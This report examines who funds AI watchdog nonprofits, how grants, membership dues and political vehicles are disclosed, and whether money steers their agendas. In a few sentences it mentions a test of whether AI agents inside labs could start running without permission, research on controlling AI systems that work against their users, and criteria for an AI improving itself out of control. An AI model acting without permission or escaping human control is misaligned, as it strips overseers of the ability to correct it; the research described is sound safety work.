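# Who Funds AI Watchdogs, and Whether the Money Shapes Their Work

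## What AI watchdogs are and how money reaches them

AI watchdogs are nonprofits that monitor AI companies or governments' use of AI, or argue for rules on them. Some test new AI systems for dangerous abilities, some take companies to court, and some write briefings for legislators to read before a vote. Few could cover their expenses with what they sell, so they depend on foundations, rich individuals, companies and governments. Critics have accused each of these types of funder of dictating what the watchdogs say. The watchdogs mostly answer that donors chose to fund them because the donors already agreed with them.

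METR, for example, studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI are on track to lose control of it, and much of its work is testing. METR's *Why donate?* includes among its projects a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission, in which all four companies took part. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of tech companies, tends to argue its case in public. One of its staff testified before the New York City Council in October 2026, and a month later the institute addressed a statement on a jobs bill to Congress. Older civil liberties groups are more likely to sue. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the facial recognition company Clearview AI in 2020 for taking people's faceprints without their consent. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund brings lawmakers together with engineers, business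 leaders and national security experts, and presses for federal policy.

Watchdogs also do duller work. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), a paper on AI governance, lists tasks such as monitoring how regulations are put into practice, tracking whether technical standards are adopted, and building expertise in organisations that lack it. It also argues that nonprofits cannot keep the staff for any of this without steady, independent money.

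### Safety-focused and rights-focused groups

Safety-focused groups worry mainly about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Examples are METR; the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 published a one-sentence warning about extinction that the heads of several AI companies signed; and SaferAI, a French group that grades companies on how they manage risk. Rights-focused groups, such as AI Now and the ACLU, concentrate on harms to people's rights in areas such as discrimination, surveillance, labour and privacy. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, roughly fits this second category.

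The two communities have different origins. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the safety side to futurist and "rationalist" circles of the 2000s and then to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. They trace AI ethics, the research field closest to the rights-focused groups, to engineering and computing ethics and to worries about autonomous weapons, lost jobs and biased algorithms. Campos founded SaferAI, so he writes as a participant. He and Schiff warn that their sketch misdescribes many of the people and organisations in it.

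The AI safety and AI ethics communities look more separate when one counts papers and co-authorships than when one counts what each author has written over time. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers by whether their keywords came from AI safety, AI ethics or both. Only 609 papers, under a tenth, drew on both, and 83% of co-authorships stayed inside one community. But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields somewhere in their work. The study covers researchers, many of them at universities and companies, so nonprofits may mix more or less. Roytburg and Miller also describe a "distraction argument", held by some on the ethics side, that attention to unlikely catastrophes draws money and talent away from people whom AI is harming now.

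Many groups don't fit neatly under either label. The AI Now Institute focuses on rights but also comments on safety, as in its *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot* (2026), to which its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, contributed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names its civil society reviewers in a single alphabetical list that includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and SaferAI. The Partnership on AI is even harder to classify. Tech companies, civil society groups and universities founded it together, and companies hold half the seats on its board under the bylaws described in its *Transparency and Governance*.

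### The channels

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI and takes no position on policy, publishes a page that lists funding from nearly every channel. The largest entries are general operating support, which the recipient may spend as it likes. One of these grants, for $22.7 million in October 2026, came from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Coefficient Giving also gives Epoch project grants, which the recipient must spend on an agreed task. One of them provided $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres.

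Watchdogs value general support because it leaves them free to choose their next study. The AI Now Institute cites it as a sign of independence, writing that its funding generally supports broad goals and is not tied to specific projects. A single grant can combine general and project support. The Ford Foundation describes a grant of $1,015,000 to AI Now as general support for research plus project support for "institutional strengthening". *Ctrl-F-Resist* (2026), a study of groups that monitor the far right online, finds that one-off project grants are poorly suited to monitoring, which has no end date. AI watchdogs do much the same kind of work. A donor who funds a project has a say over the topic at the start, but general support still gives the donor leverage at renewal, when the whole payroll may be at stake.

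Some money arrives through intermediaries such as donor-advised funds, which are accounts held at a sponsoring charity. According to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, the sponsor gains legal control of the money once the donor pays it in, but the donor can still advise where it goes. The recipient's records may then show only the sponsor. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, an automated summary of tax filings, lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust among the center's major funders. Both organisations run donor-advised funds for many clients, so an outsider cannot tell whose money it was. Epoch chooses to name the donors behind such gifts.

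In regranting, a donor gives money to an intermediary, or to a person with a budget there, who picks the recipients. Epoch received $200,000 through Manifund, a regranting platform, to pilot a new benchmark. Pooled funds work similarly but combine money from several donors. The Partnership on AI (2026) received $500,000 from one such fund, Humanity AI. In both arrangements, a donor who wanted to steer a particular watchdog would have to go through the intermediary, which gains whatever influence the donor gives up.

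Companies can fund watchdogs through membership fees. Each company that joins the Partnership on AI makes a yearly contribution, which the organisation classes as a charitable gift for general operations. The Partnership's older *Frequently Asked Questions* called these payments "membership dues". A gift without conditions gives no single company a contractual claim on a project, but the classification doesn't settle what would happen if several members quit at once.

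Companies also pay watchdogs for work. Epoch has built a mathematics benchmark for OpenAI and evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. It says it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, to avoid subsidising its clients. It also says it gives priority to projects where it keeps editorial control over what it publishes.

Watchdogs also receive support in the form of computing, since testing an advanced model can be expensive. METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them. Tokens are the units in which companies measure use of their models. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has listed free model access among the incentives that work against its independence. In the same post, she wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a leading AI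 company makes or directs. A grant for computing, such as the $600,000 that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch in July 2026, lets a group pay for its own computing.

### What the public can see

A US group's legal form affects how politically active it can be. Types of nonprofit are named after sections of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity, and a 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organisation, which can do far more political work. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections. Many causes have one of each. The Center for AI Safety (2025) is a 501(c)(3) with a sister 501(c)(4), the Action Fund.

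| Legal form | What it may do | Who learns the donors' names |
|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Research, education, some lobbying; no campaigning for candidates | The IRS, for larger donors |
| Private foundation, also a 501(c)(3) | Mainly gives grants | The IRS and the public |
| 501(c)(4) | Unlimited lobbying, some election work | Nobody, unless the IRS asks |
| Super PAC | Unlimited spending for or against federal candidates, but no gifts to them | The election regulator and the public |
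| Nonprofit in the EU Transparency Register | Lobbies EU institutions | The public, for the largest contributors only |

The main US record of nonprofit funding is Form 990, a yearly return that most larger nonprofits file and anyone may read. Nonprofits list their large donors on an attachment, Schedule B. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), the public may see how much each large donor gave to a charity, but generally not the donor's name. A reader can therefore learn that one donor supplied 40% of a charity's contributions, but not who it was. Fees for services are not contributions, so a contract with an AI company does not appear on the schedule. Charities also do not count donated services as contributions, so the return may include no figure for free use of an AI model.

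A 501(c)(4) discloses less. In May 2020, new Treasury regulations ended its duty to send donors' names to the IRS, though it must still keep the names and produce them on request (Inside Political Law, 2020). The Action Fund's first return showed revenue of $718,870, expenses of $139,139 and a staff of two, according to the nonprofit database Cause IQ. These figures give some idea of the operation's scale but don't identify its funders.

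Super PACs name their donors, but a donor can be another organisation, and Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that the original source of the money may never be disclosed. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, is an example. The only publicly known source of the total reported in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) is Anthropic, which gave $20 million. Anthropic barred the use of its gift to influence federal elections, but by April 2026 Public First Action had given at least $5.5 million to super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* infers that this money came from other donors, who are not named in any filing. Public First Action's main opponent, the super PAC Leading the Future, discloses its own donors but also funds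 a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which does not disclose its donors. A 501(c)(4) can also reach voters without going through a super PAC. According to NOTUS, it can run advertisements about a candidate's record on AI, and if they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it only has to file its yearly return with the IRS.

Foundation funding is the easiest to trace, because foundations list their grants in their tax returns and many also keep a searchable list online. The Ford Foundation's entry for AI Now, for example, gives the amount, purpose, approval date, and start and end dates. By searching enough of these lists, a researcher can reconstruct much of a watchdog's foundation income. Watchdogs' own websites vary more in what they disclose. Epoch gives dates, and in most cases amounts, for gifts of $70,000 or more, while METR names its main supporters without saying how much each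 gave.

The EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* require nonprofits to declare their total budget, their main types of funding, and any contributor who gave more than both €10,000 and 10% of the budget. Registration is formally voluntary, but European Commissioners meet only lobbyists who have registered. The double threshold lets bigger organisations leave larger donors unnamed. A group with a budget of €100,000 must name a donor who gives €15,000, while a group with €3 million could take €300,000 from one company without naming it. The groups supply the figures themselves, and the register's staff monitor their quality. Public money is not always easier to trace. According to Delano, the European Court of Auditors found that the Commission's accounting system had not recorded, for more than 90% of the bodies it paid from 2021 to 2023, whether they were NGOs.

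No disclosure rule on either side of the Atlantic covers the applications a funder turned down, the conversations before a proposal was submitted, or the drafts a group decided not to publish, although most arguments about influence depend on these things.

### Four words for what money might do

The term *capture* was first applied to governments. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses it for industry co-opting regulation so that private welfare comes before public welfare. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a much wider definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, almost all successful lobbying is capture. A narrower definition is more useful for watchdogs, in which capture means that a body meant to serve the public comes to serve the interest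 it should check.

*Agenda-setting* is influence over which questions people study and argue about, rather than the answers they reach. When Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on how industry influences AI policy, 15 named agenda-setting, more than named any other channel. The experts were describing pressure on policy as a whole, so the count is weak evidence about nonprofits in particular. In a better-known case of agenda-setting, this time by a donor, the political scientist Megan Ming Francis has argued that the Garland Fund, a left-leaning foundation, drew the NAACP away from its fight against racial violence and towards education, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy recounts. Francis calls this "movement capture", which Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) explains as the power of wealthy funders to change a grassroots group's priorities. It was not capture in the narrower sense, because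 the NAACP did not exist to check the Garland Fund.

A *selection effect* occurs when a funder changes the balance of a field by paying those who already agree with it, without changing anyone's mind. *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* (2017) compared foundation grants from 1961 to 2000 with an inventory of American environmental groups, and found that the money favoured older, mainstream groups that avoided protest. Selection alone could explain that pattern, although some groups may have given up protest to qualify. An *influence effect* occurs when a group says or does something different because of who pays it. This is a stronger claim, and to show it a critic needs some idea of what the group would have done otherwise.

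The terms overlap, and a hypothetical grant helps show where. Suppose a foundation that is rich from shares in an AI company gives a small watchdog $400,000 to test whether chatbots could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the watchdog had already planned the tests, had a second donor ready to pay for them, and publishes what it would have published anyway, then the grant has changed nothing except to free the second donor's money for other uses.

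In another version of this example, there is no second donor, and the foundation turns down a rival applicant that wanted to study chatbots in welfare offices. The rival then closes. No one has changed their views, but the field now knows more about weapons and less about welfare. This is a selection effect, and it also sets the agenda. If the watchdog had instead planned to study welfare offices and switched topics to win the grant, the agenda would have changed through an influence effect, even if every finding were honest.

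Suppose, finally, that the company's own chatbot ranks worst of five in the tests, and the director moves that result to an appendix to keep the foundation happy. The money has influenced the answer. One softened report doesn't amount to capture, but the watchdog would be captured if, ten years later, the foundation paid most of the salaries and the watchdog reliably opposed whatever rules the company opposed.

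The foundation's website would list the grant the same way in every version, with a name, a sum, a date and a line about biological weapons. Telling the versions apart requires other evidence, such as the watchdog's plans before the grant, its record on the company before and after, or what happened to the applicants who received no grant.

Competing accounts of watchdog funding differ on what such evidence would show. One dispute is whether grants change what groups say or donors choose groups that were already saying it. Another is whether funders decide which questions get studied, even when the answers are honest. The accounts also differ on whether watchdogs go easy on companies whose rising shares made their donors rich, and on whether rules about disclosure, conflicts of interest or the mix of donors can prevent money from influencing the work where it otherwise would.

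## The view that tech companies pay for mild criticism

Critics of the tech industry argue that its companies pay for mild criticism. They say the companies fund nonprofits and academics who will talk about bias or transparency but won't press for laws that would keep a profitable product off the market. The recipients may be sincere, but a company still gains if well-funded moderates fill the panels and legislative hearings while people who want a ban have to argue from outside. The claim is mainly about who gets funded and which issues get discussed, although some of the critics also say that company-backed bodies soften what their members write.

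### What the companies give

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington group that works on civil liberties online, publishes a list of its donors, grouped by how much they gave. According to CDT's *Financials*, companies supplied 24% of its $10.5 million income in 2024 and foundations 56%. Google and Meta each gave at least $500,000, together almost a tenth of the income and possibly more, since the top band has no upper limit. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft each gave at least $100,000, OpenAI at least $50,000 and Anthropic at least $10,000. Events brought in another $1.1 million, and the donor list does not show who paid for them.

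Some think tanks receive similar sums. Amazon and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, each gave Brookings between $500,000 and $999,999 in the second half of 2025 (Brookings, 2026), though Brookings works on far more than technology. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies AI and national security, gets less from individual companies. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Apple, Google Research, Microsoft and the AI data company Scale AI in the $15,000 to $199,999 band.

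Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of data-driven technology, began with Microsoft's money. Microsoft and its research arm are the only funders it lists for 2013. The last Microsoft grant came in 2017, according to the institute's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023), and since then nearly all its funders have been foundations and public bodies. Some ties to industry remained. The founder, danah boyd, still worked at Microsoft Research in 2023, and the funders for 2024 included a technology ethics lab that IBM runs with the University of Notre Dame.

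A company can also stop giving, and outsiders may struggle to find out whether it has. Google publishes a list of the organisations that receive its largest contributions. According to the Tech Transparency Project (2025), a campaign group critical of the industry, Google removed more than 200 organisations from the list in early 2025, including 58 that worked on diversity, equity and inclusion. The group could not tell whether Google had stopped funding these organisations or had only stopped listing them.

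OpenAI's grants to think tanks are small. In August 2026, the company announced 14 grants worth $1 million in total, or about $71,000 each on average, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). Chalfant noted in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (2026) that the American recipients come from across the political spectrum. For example, the conservative American Enterprise Institute will work with the liberal Urban Institute on how AI disrupts jobs.

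The grants followed a policy paper OpenAI published in April 2026. OpenAI says it wants recipients to challenge the paper's ideas as well as build on them. Some projects could reach conclusions that OpenAI wouldn't welcome. The Tax Foundation will compare ways of raising revenue as AI spreads, and the Institute for Security and Technology will draft criteria for responding to an AI system that improves itself out of control. But none of the 14 project summaries describes a study of bans, licensing or legal liability for AI developers, while one project is about how US states can expand electricity supply to meet demand from data centres. More than 400 people and organisations applied. OpenAI hasn't published the rejected proposals, so outsiders can't tell whether it rejected studies of stricter rules or received none.

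OpenAI also pays for research on how chatbots may harm their users. It offered up to $2 million in *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) and $5 million in *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026).

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more to give. It held equity worth roughly $130 billion in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). Much of its giving goes to groups that don't monitor AI companies. It gave $50 million in its first round of community grants (OpenAI Foundation, *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, 2026) and another $50 million to 163 local nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). More than $125 million is for health data (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026), and $60 million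 is for weather and crop forecasts (OpenAI Foundation, *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*, 2026).

The foundation's programme on "AI resilience" matters more to watchdogs. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants under the programme, and listed independent institutions to evaluate models among the things the field needs. An evaluator that accepted such a grant would be testing OpenAI's models with money from a foundation whose wealth depends on OpenAI. Donors with shares in Anthropic can create the same kind of conflict.

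Some companies also pool their money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI back the AI Safety Fund, which started in October 2023 and also has philanthropic donors. The fund totals more than $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first, but announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, which is the companies' own industry body, has managed the fund directly since then, so it now handles grants for independent evaluation of its members' models. The fund chose its latest recipients from over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. CSET lists the fund among its donors at $200,000 to $499,999, a higher band than it lists for any single tech company.

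Tech companies help fund Britain's Alignment Project, but a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, awards the money to researchers. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the project, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed, according to Cummings (2026) in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*.

### The case against company money

Rodrigo Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame left in August 2019, after the lab's director, Joichi Ito, acknowledged taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. That December, The Intercept published Ochigame's essay about the experience, *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). The essay argues that talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable limits on controversial technology.

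In Ochigame's account, tech companies accept voluntary principles or rules that require technical adjustments, but they oppose laws that restrict or ban a product. Research on making algorithms fair suits them because it aims to repair the product. The main example was facial recognition, which four cities, including San Francisco, banned in 2019, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a law that would require tests for bias. Ochigame added that large firms may prefer a mild law to none, since they can more easily afford the staff to comply.

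That last point answers the obvious objection that companies often support regulation. It also makes the argument harder to test, because if voluntary codes and moderate laws both count as wins for the industry, only a ban or severe restriction would count as a loss.

This view doesn't depend on anyone lying. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork was lead author on a 2012 paper that helped found research on algorithmic fairness. She told Ochigame that discriminatory advertising had long troubled her, and that her managers at Microsoft encouraged the work because the firm was building a new advertising system and wanted to avoid trouble with regulators. Ochigame believed her motives were honest. Microsoft had an interest in her question, and she would probably have found the same answers whoever paid for the work.

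The essay's strongest evidence is its testimony, including private messages in which insiders complained about the industry's influence. Its general account of who paid is weaker. Ito helped run a $27 million AI ethics fund. Most of its money came from two tech investors, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, but these were not company grants. Ochigame also wrote that most well-funded work on "ethical AI" fits the industry's agenda, but gave no count to support this.

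In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who co-founded the AI Now Institute, focused less on grants than on researchers' dependence on tech companies. She argued that modern AI relies on data and computing power held by a few companies, which can therefore shape what researchers learn about AI even without funding them. She compared these companies with the US military, which influenced academic research during the Cold War and punished dissenters, and warned that the public could lose knowledge of AI's harms just when regulators need it. The Grey Hoodie Project, a study of tech funding in universities, similarly compares tech companies with tobacco companies.

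If Whittaker is right, refusing corporate grants only partly protects a watchdog. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it needs access to their models to test them, and a company could withdraw free tokens as easily as a grant.

The Tech Transparency Project is blunter in *Working the Refs*, saying that companies fund think tanks, advocacy groups and local chambers of commerce, which then often amplify the companies' views. Shared views are weak evidence of influence, because companies have good reason to seek out groups that already agree with them. Evidence that a donor punished a recipient would be stronger. The best-known allegation of that kind involves Google and the think tank New America, and comes from the field of internet policy.

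### The Partnership on AI

Ochigame's main example is the Partnership on AI (PAI). Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it in September 2016. PAI says civil society groups and universities helped found it, but the multi-year grants that first supported it came from those companies and Apple. Six nonprofit directors joined six company directors on the board. ProPublica's digest of PAI's tax returns, *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, lists Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, as chair for every year from 2017 to 2023.

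Under PAI's rules, directors approve the overall strategy but don't decide the conclusions of individual projects. The board also votes on every new member, so the directors from companies have a say in who joins.

An early dispute concerned bail. In 2018, California passed a bill that would have replaced cash bail with a system that relied more on algorithms that score the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement for the state's Judicial Council. Ochigame and three colleagues at the Media Lab opposed any use of these scores and objected that the draft treated the problem as a technical one that better data could solve. They urged Ito to leave PAI. He stayed, but complained in a private message that PAI's members "water down stuff we try to say".

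Ochigame documents only one change to the draft, and it favoured the critics. PAI's staff added that many experts think no one should be jailed on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a meek concession, and an easy one, because none of the major companies in PAI sold risk assessment tools. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) gives a more favourable account, in which PAI opposed the use of algorithms in pretrial risk assessment.

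Facial recognition was a harder test, since Amazon and Microsoft both sold it. PAI published an educational resource for policymakers in 2020 and took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. The contrast with bail fits Ochigame's argument, but it rests on only two cases. It could also have arisen without any donor intervening, because a body that seeks agreement between companies that sell a product and campaigners who want it banned will often fail to reach a position. PAI also rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a policy paper, so outsiders could not check who had asked for what.

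Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI (PAI) in October 2020, about a year after joining. It had joined with reservations, writing in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow. In its resignation letter, Access Now described "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had not found that PAI changed the attitude of member companies or got them to consult civil society regularly. It wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric tools that allow mass surveillance, and it had concluded that PAI's publications could never match that position.

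Access Now did not claim in its letter that donors had altered a text. It held much the same views when it joined PAI and when it left, so its own record shows no influence effect. But PAI lost a member that wanted bans. If other groups that want bans also leave, PAI will become milder even though none of its members has changed its mind.

Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. As evidence of progress, she pointed to a deepfake detection contest in which Facebook and Microsoft had taken part. She also said that PAI's work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but declined to name the participants. On facial recognition, she said PAI chose its positions case by case, according to where it could have the most impact.

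Companies still supplied most of PAI's revenue in 2025, at 53%, and philanthropy supplied the other 47%, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). Total revenue was $9.0 million in 2024, up from $6.5 million the year before. PAI ran a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million, less than a year's spending. A smaller reserve makes it harder for PAI to risk offending the companies that renew their contributions each year. The $500,000 from Humanity AI in May 2026 helps a little. Some company money is set aside for specific purposes. For example, PAI and Microsoft launched a fund in March 2025 to support a new group of AI experts, according to a Partnership on AI news item.

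The ACLU, the AI Now Institute, CDT and Data & Society remain PAI partners, alongside Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Human Rights Watch, which VentureBeat named as members in 2020, are no longer on the list, and PAI gives no reason. Much of what PAI published in 2025 was voluntary guidance for companies, such as guidelines on collecting demographic data. It also worked on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is tied to binding law.

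### How the recipients answer

Groups that accept company money, or sit on bodies that do, say this gives them access to people who can change a product. They also learn things outsiders would struggle to find out. Eighteen organisations, including Google, gave PAI case studies of how they handle AI-generated media. These benefits are real, but the companies decide what to share, which is the dependence Whittaker described.

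CDT says its donors have no influence over its projects or priorities. It can also point to its varied income. In 2025 the Packard Foundation awarded it $1.2 million for general support over 38 months (Packard Foundation, *Center for Democracy and Technology*). That is about $380,000 a year, less than either Google or Meta gave in 2024. If both companies stopped giving, CDT would lose at least 9% of its income, which would hurt but probably not close it. PAI could hardly survive in its present form if all its corporate donors quit.

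The best evidence against this view would be a record of watchdogs taking positions that cost their donors money. The ACLU, Amnesty and EFF all led or supported bans on facial recognition while they belonged to PAI alongside companies that sold it. Membership didn't silence them, but membership is not a grant, and none of them depended on PAI for salaries. The AI Now Institute is a better example. Microsoft, Google and DeepMind paid part of its early costs, according to The Intercept, and the institute still became a prominent critic of the industry's power. Company money evidently doesn't stop every recipient from criticizing the industry, but one case can't show how many others softened their work, or chose safer subjects, to keep a grant.

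The sums are also small compared with what companies spend directly on politics. The number of lobbyists working for OpenAI has risen sevenfold, and Meta has hired dozens more, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks money in US politics. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own groups for state elections. On the other side, Axios reported on 14 October 2026, in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that safety groups and donors had put in $48 million. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action was almost twice CDT's income for 2024. The gift also counts against the claim that company money always favours voluntary standards, since Public First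 Action campaigns for AI safeguards in law. But Ochigame's point about mild laws still applies, because a large developer may welcome rules that it can meet more cheaply than its smaller rivals can.

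## The view that a few donors made extinction risk the agenda

Other critics worry less about tech companies than about a few rich donors, most of them linked to effective altruism. They argue that these donors paid for the research groups, think tanks and fellowships that moved human extinction from the fringe of AI policy to near its centre. Critics on the right say the donors funded a panic to justify regulation, while critics on the left say the funding drew attention away from harms that AI already causes. Both groups mostly claim that donors set the agenda by choosing which people and ideas to support, and few claim that a donor ever dictated a finding. It therefore matters a good deal how concentrated the money is.

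### Who pays for safety work

Rich individuals have backed the field since it was tiny. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, under another name, and from 2005 it worked on the danger that advanced AI could pose to humanity. The investor Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor, helped pay for both its warnings about advanced AI and DeepMind's attempt to build it. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to DeepMind's founders and that Thiel became the company's first investor.

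Today the largest donors by far are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, supplies most of Coefficient Giving's grant money. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), writes in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors. That leaves about four-fifths from Good Ventures.

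AI takes a growing share of the total. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, president Emily Oehlsen said Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. August 2026 alone accounted for $352 million.

When Coefficient's staff think an organisation should exist and doesn't, Oehlsen wrote, "we consider it part of our jobs to help create it". Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A typical grant now requires active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians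 into AI safety.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund asks several evaluators to estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and a computer program turns their estimates into proposed grants. This process involves more people in judging applicants than Coefficient's does, though the donors make the final decisions. Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. He and Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic.

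The Future of Life Institute (FLI), best known for a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, got most of its wealth from one gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth $665 million. Before that it had much less money. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, gave it $100,000 to $250,000 a year in general support from 2017 to 2020. FLI now depends on Buterin's gift, but he can't withhold money he has already given.

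The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was briefly another large source of funding. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's biggest benefactors until November 2022, when FTX went bankrupt and the staff of its charitable fund resigned. During Bankman-Fried's fraud trial in 2023, GZERO Media reported that FTX was trying to claw back $6.5 million in donations to the Center for AI Safety.

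Several of the larger groups rely heavily on one source of funding. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users, started with Coefficient's help and received $36 million from it in November 2025, as Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Coefficient's grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. They also recommended $68 million for Epoch AI over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four. The Center for AI Safety got nearly half its operating revenue from one source, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

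The number of donors may soon grow without more people choosing the grants. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that if the owners spent a tenth of that each year, they would give roughly $40 billion to all causes. Smith described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and, along with the OpenAI Foundation, one of the two main organisations likely to handle the new money. Good Ventures' share of the field's funding could therefore shrink while Coefficient's staff choose as many of the grants as before, or more.

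### Why the totals disagree

The best-known estimates of funding for work on existential risk from AI come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology and is a prominent critic of what she calls AI panic. In 2023 she put the total at half a billion dollars, and a later summary gave $883 million. Both figures left out FLI's $665 million, as she wrote in a post on X, and she revised them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

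Including Buterin's gift is reasonable, since the money did enter the field. But FLI can spend it over many years, so the gift is a poor guide to the size of the campaign in any one year. Adding the grants FLI makes from the gift to the gift itself also counts the same dollars twice.

On 17 October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a much larger total of $2.879 billion, with about 71% ($2.04 billion) from Coefficient. This total mixes past grants with projections. Coefficient's own figures for 2024 to 2026 add up to about $1.52 billion, but $1 billion of that is what it expected to commit in 2026, which had not yet ended. Money is also committed before it is paid. Epoch's $68 million works out at $22.7 million a year, the size of the grant Epoch recorded in October 2026. A count of commitments would put the full $68 million in 2026, while a count of payments would spread it over three years.

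The Bull Moose Project, a conservative campaign group, reached its $5.9 billion total by including different kinds of giving. *The $43 Billion Machine* counts $3.9 billion in Coefficient grants and $611 million in political donations, which leaves about $1.4 billion for other giving. The $43 billion in the title adds $37.8 billion that donors have pledged but not yet given. The group's president, Aiden Buzzetti, wrote in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report* that the money was "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes".

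That description can't be right if the $3.9 billion covers Coefficient's grants in general. Coefficient's largest announced grant, $276 million funded jointly with the charity evaluator GiveWell, pays for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to a Coefficient Giving newsletter. GiveWell announced a much larger commitment from Coefficient to its work in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Bull Moose's figure is also too low to be Coefficient's total giving, which had reached about $7 billion by September 2026.

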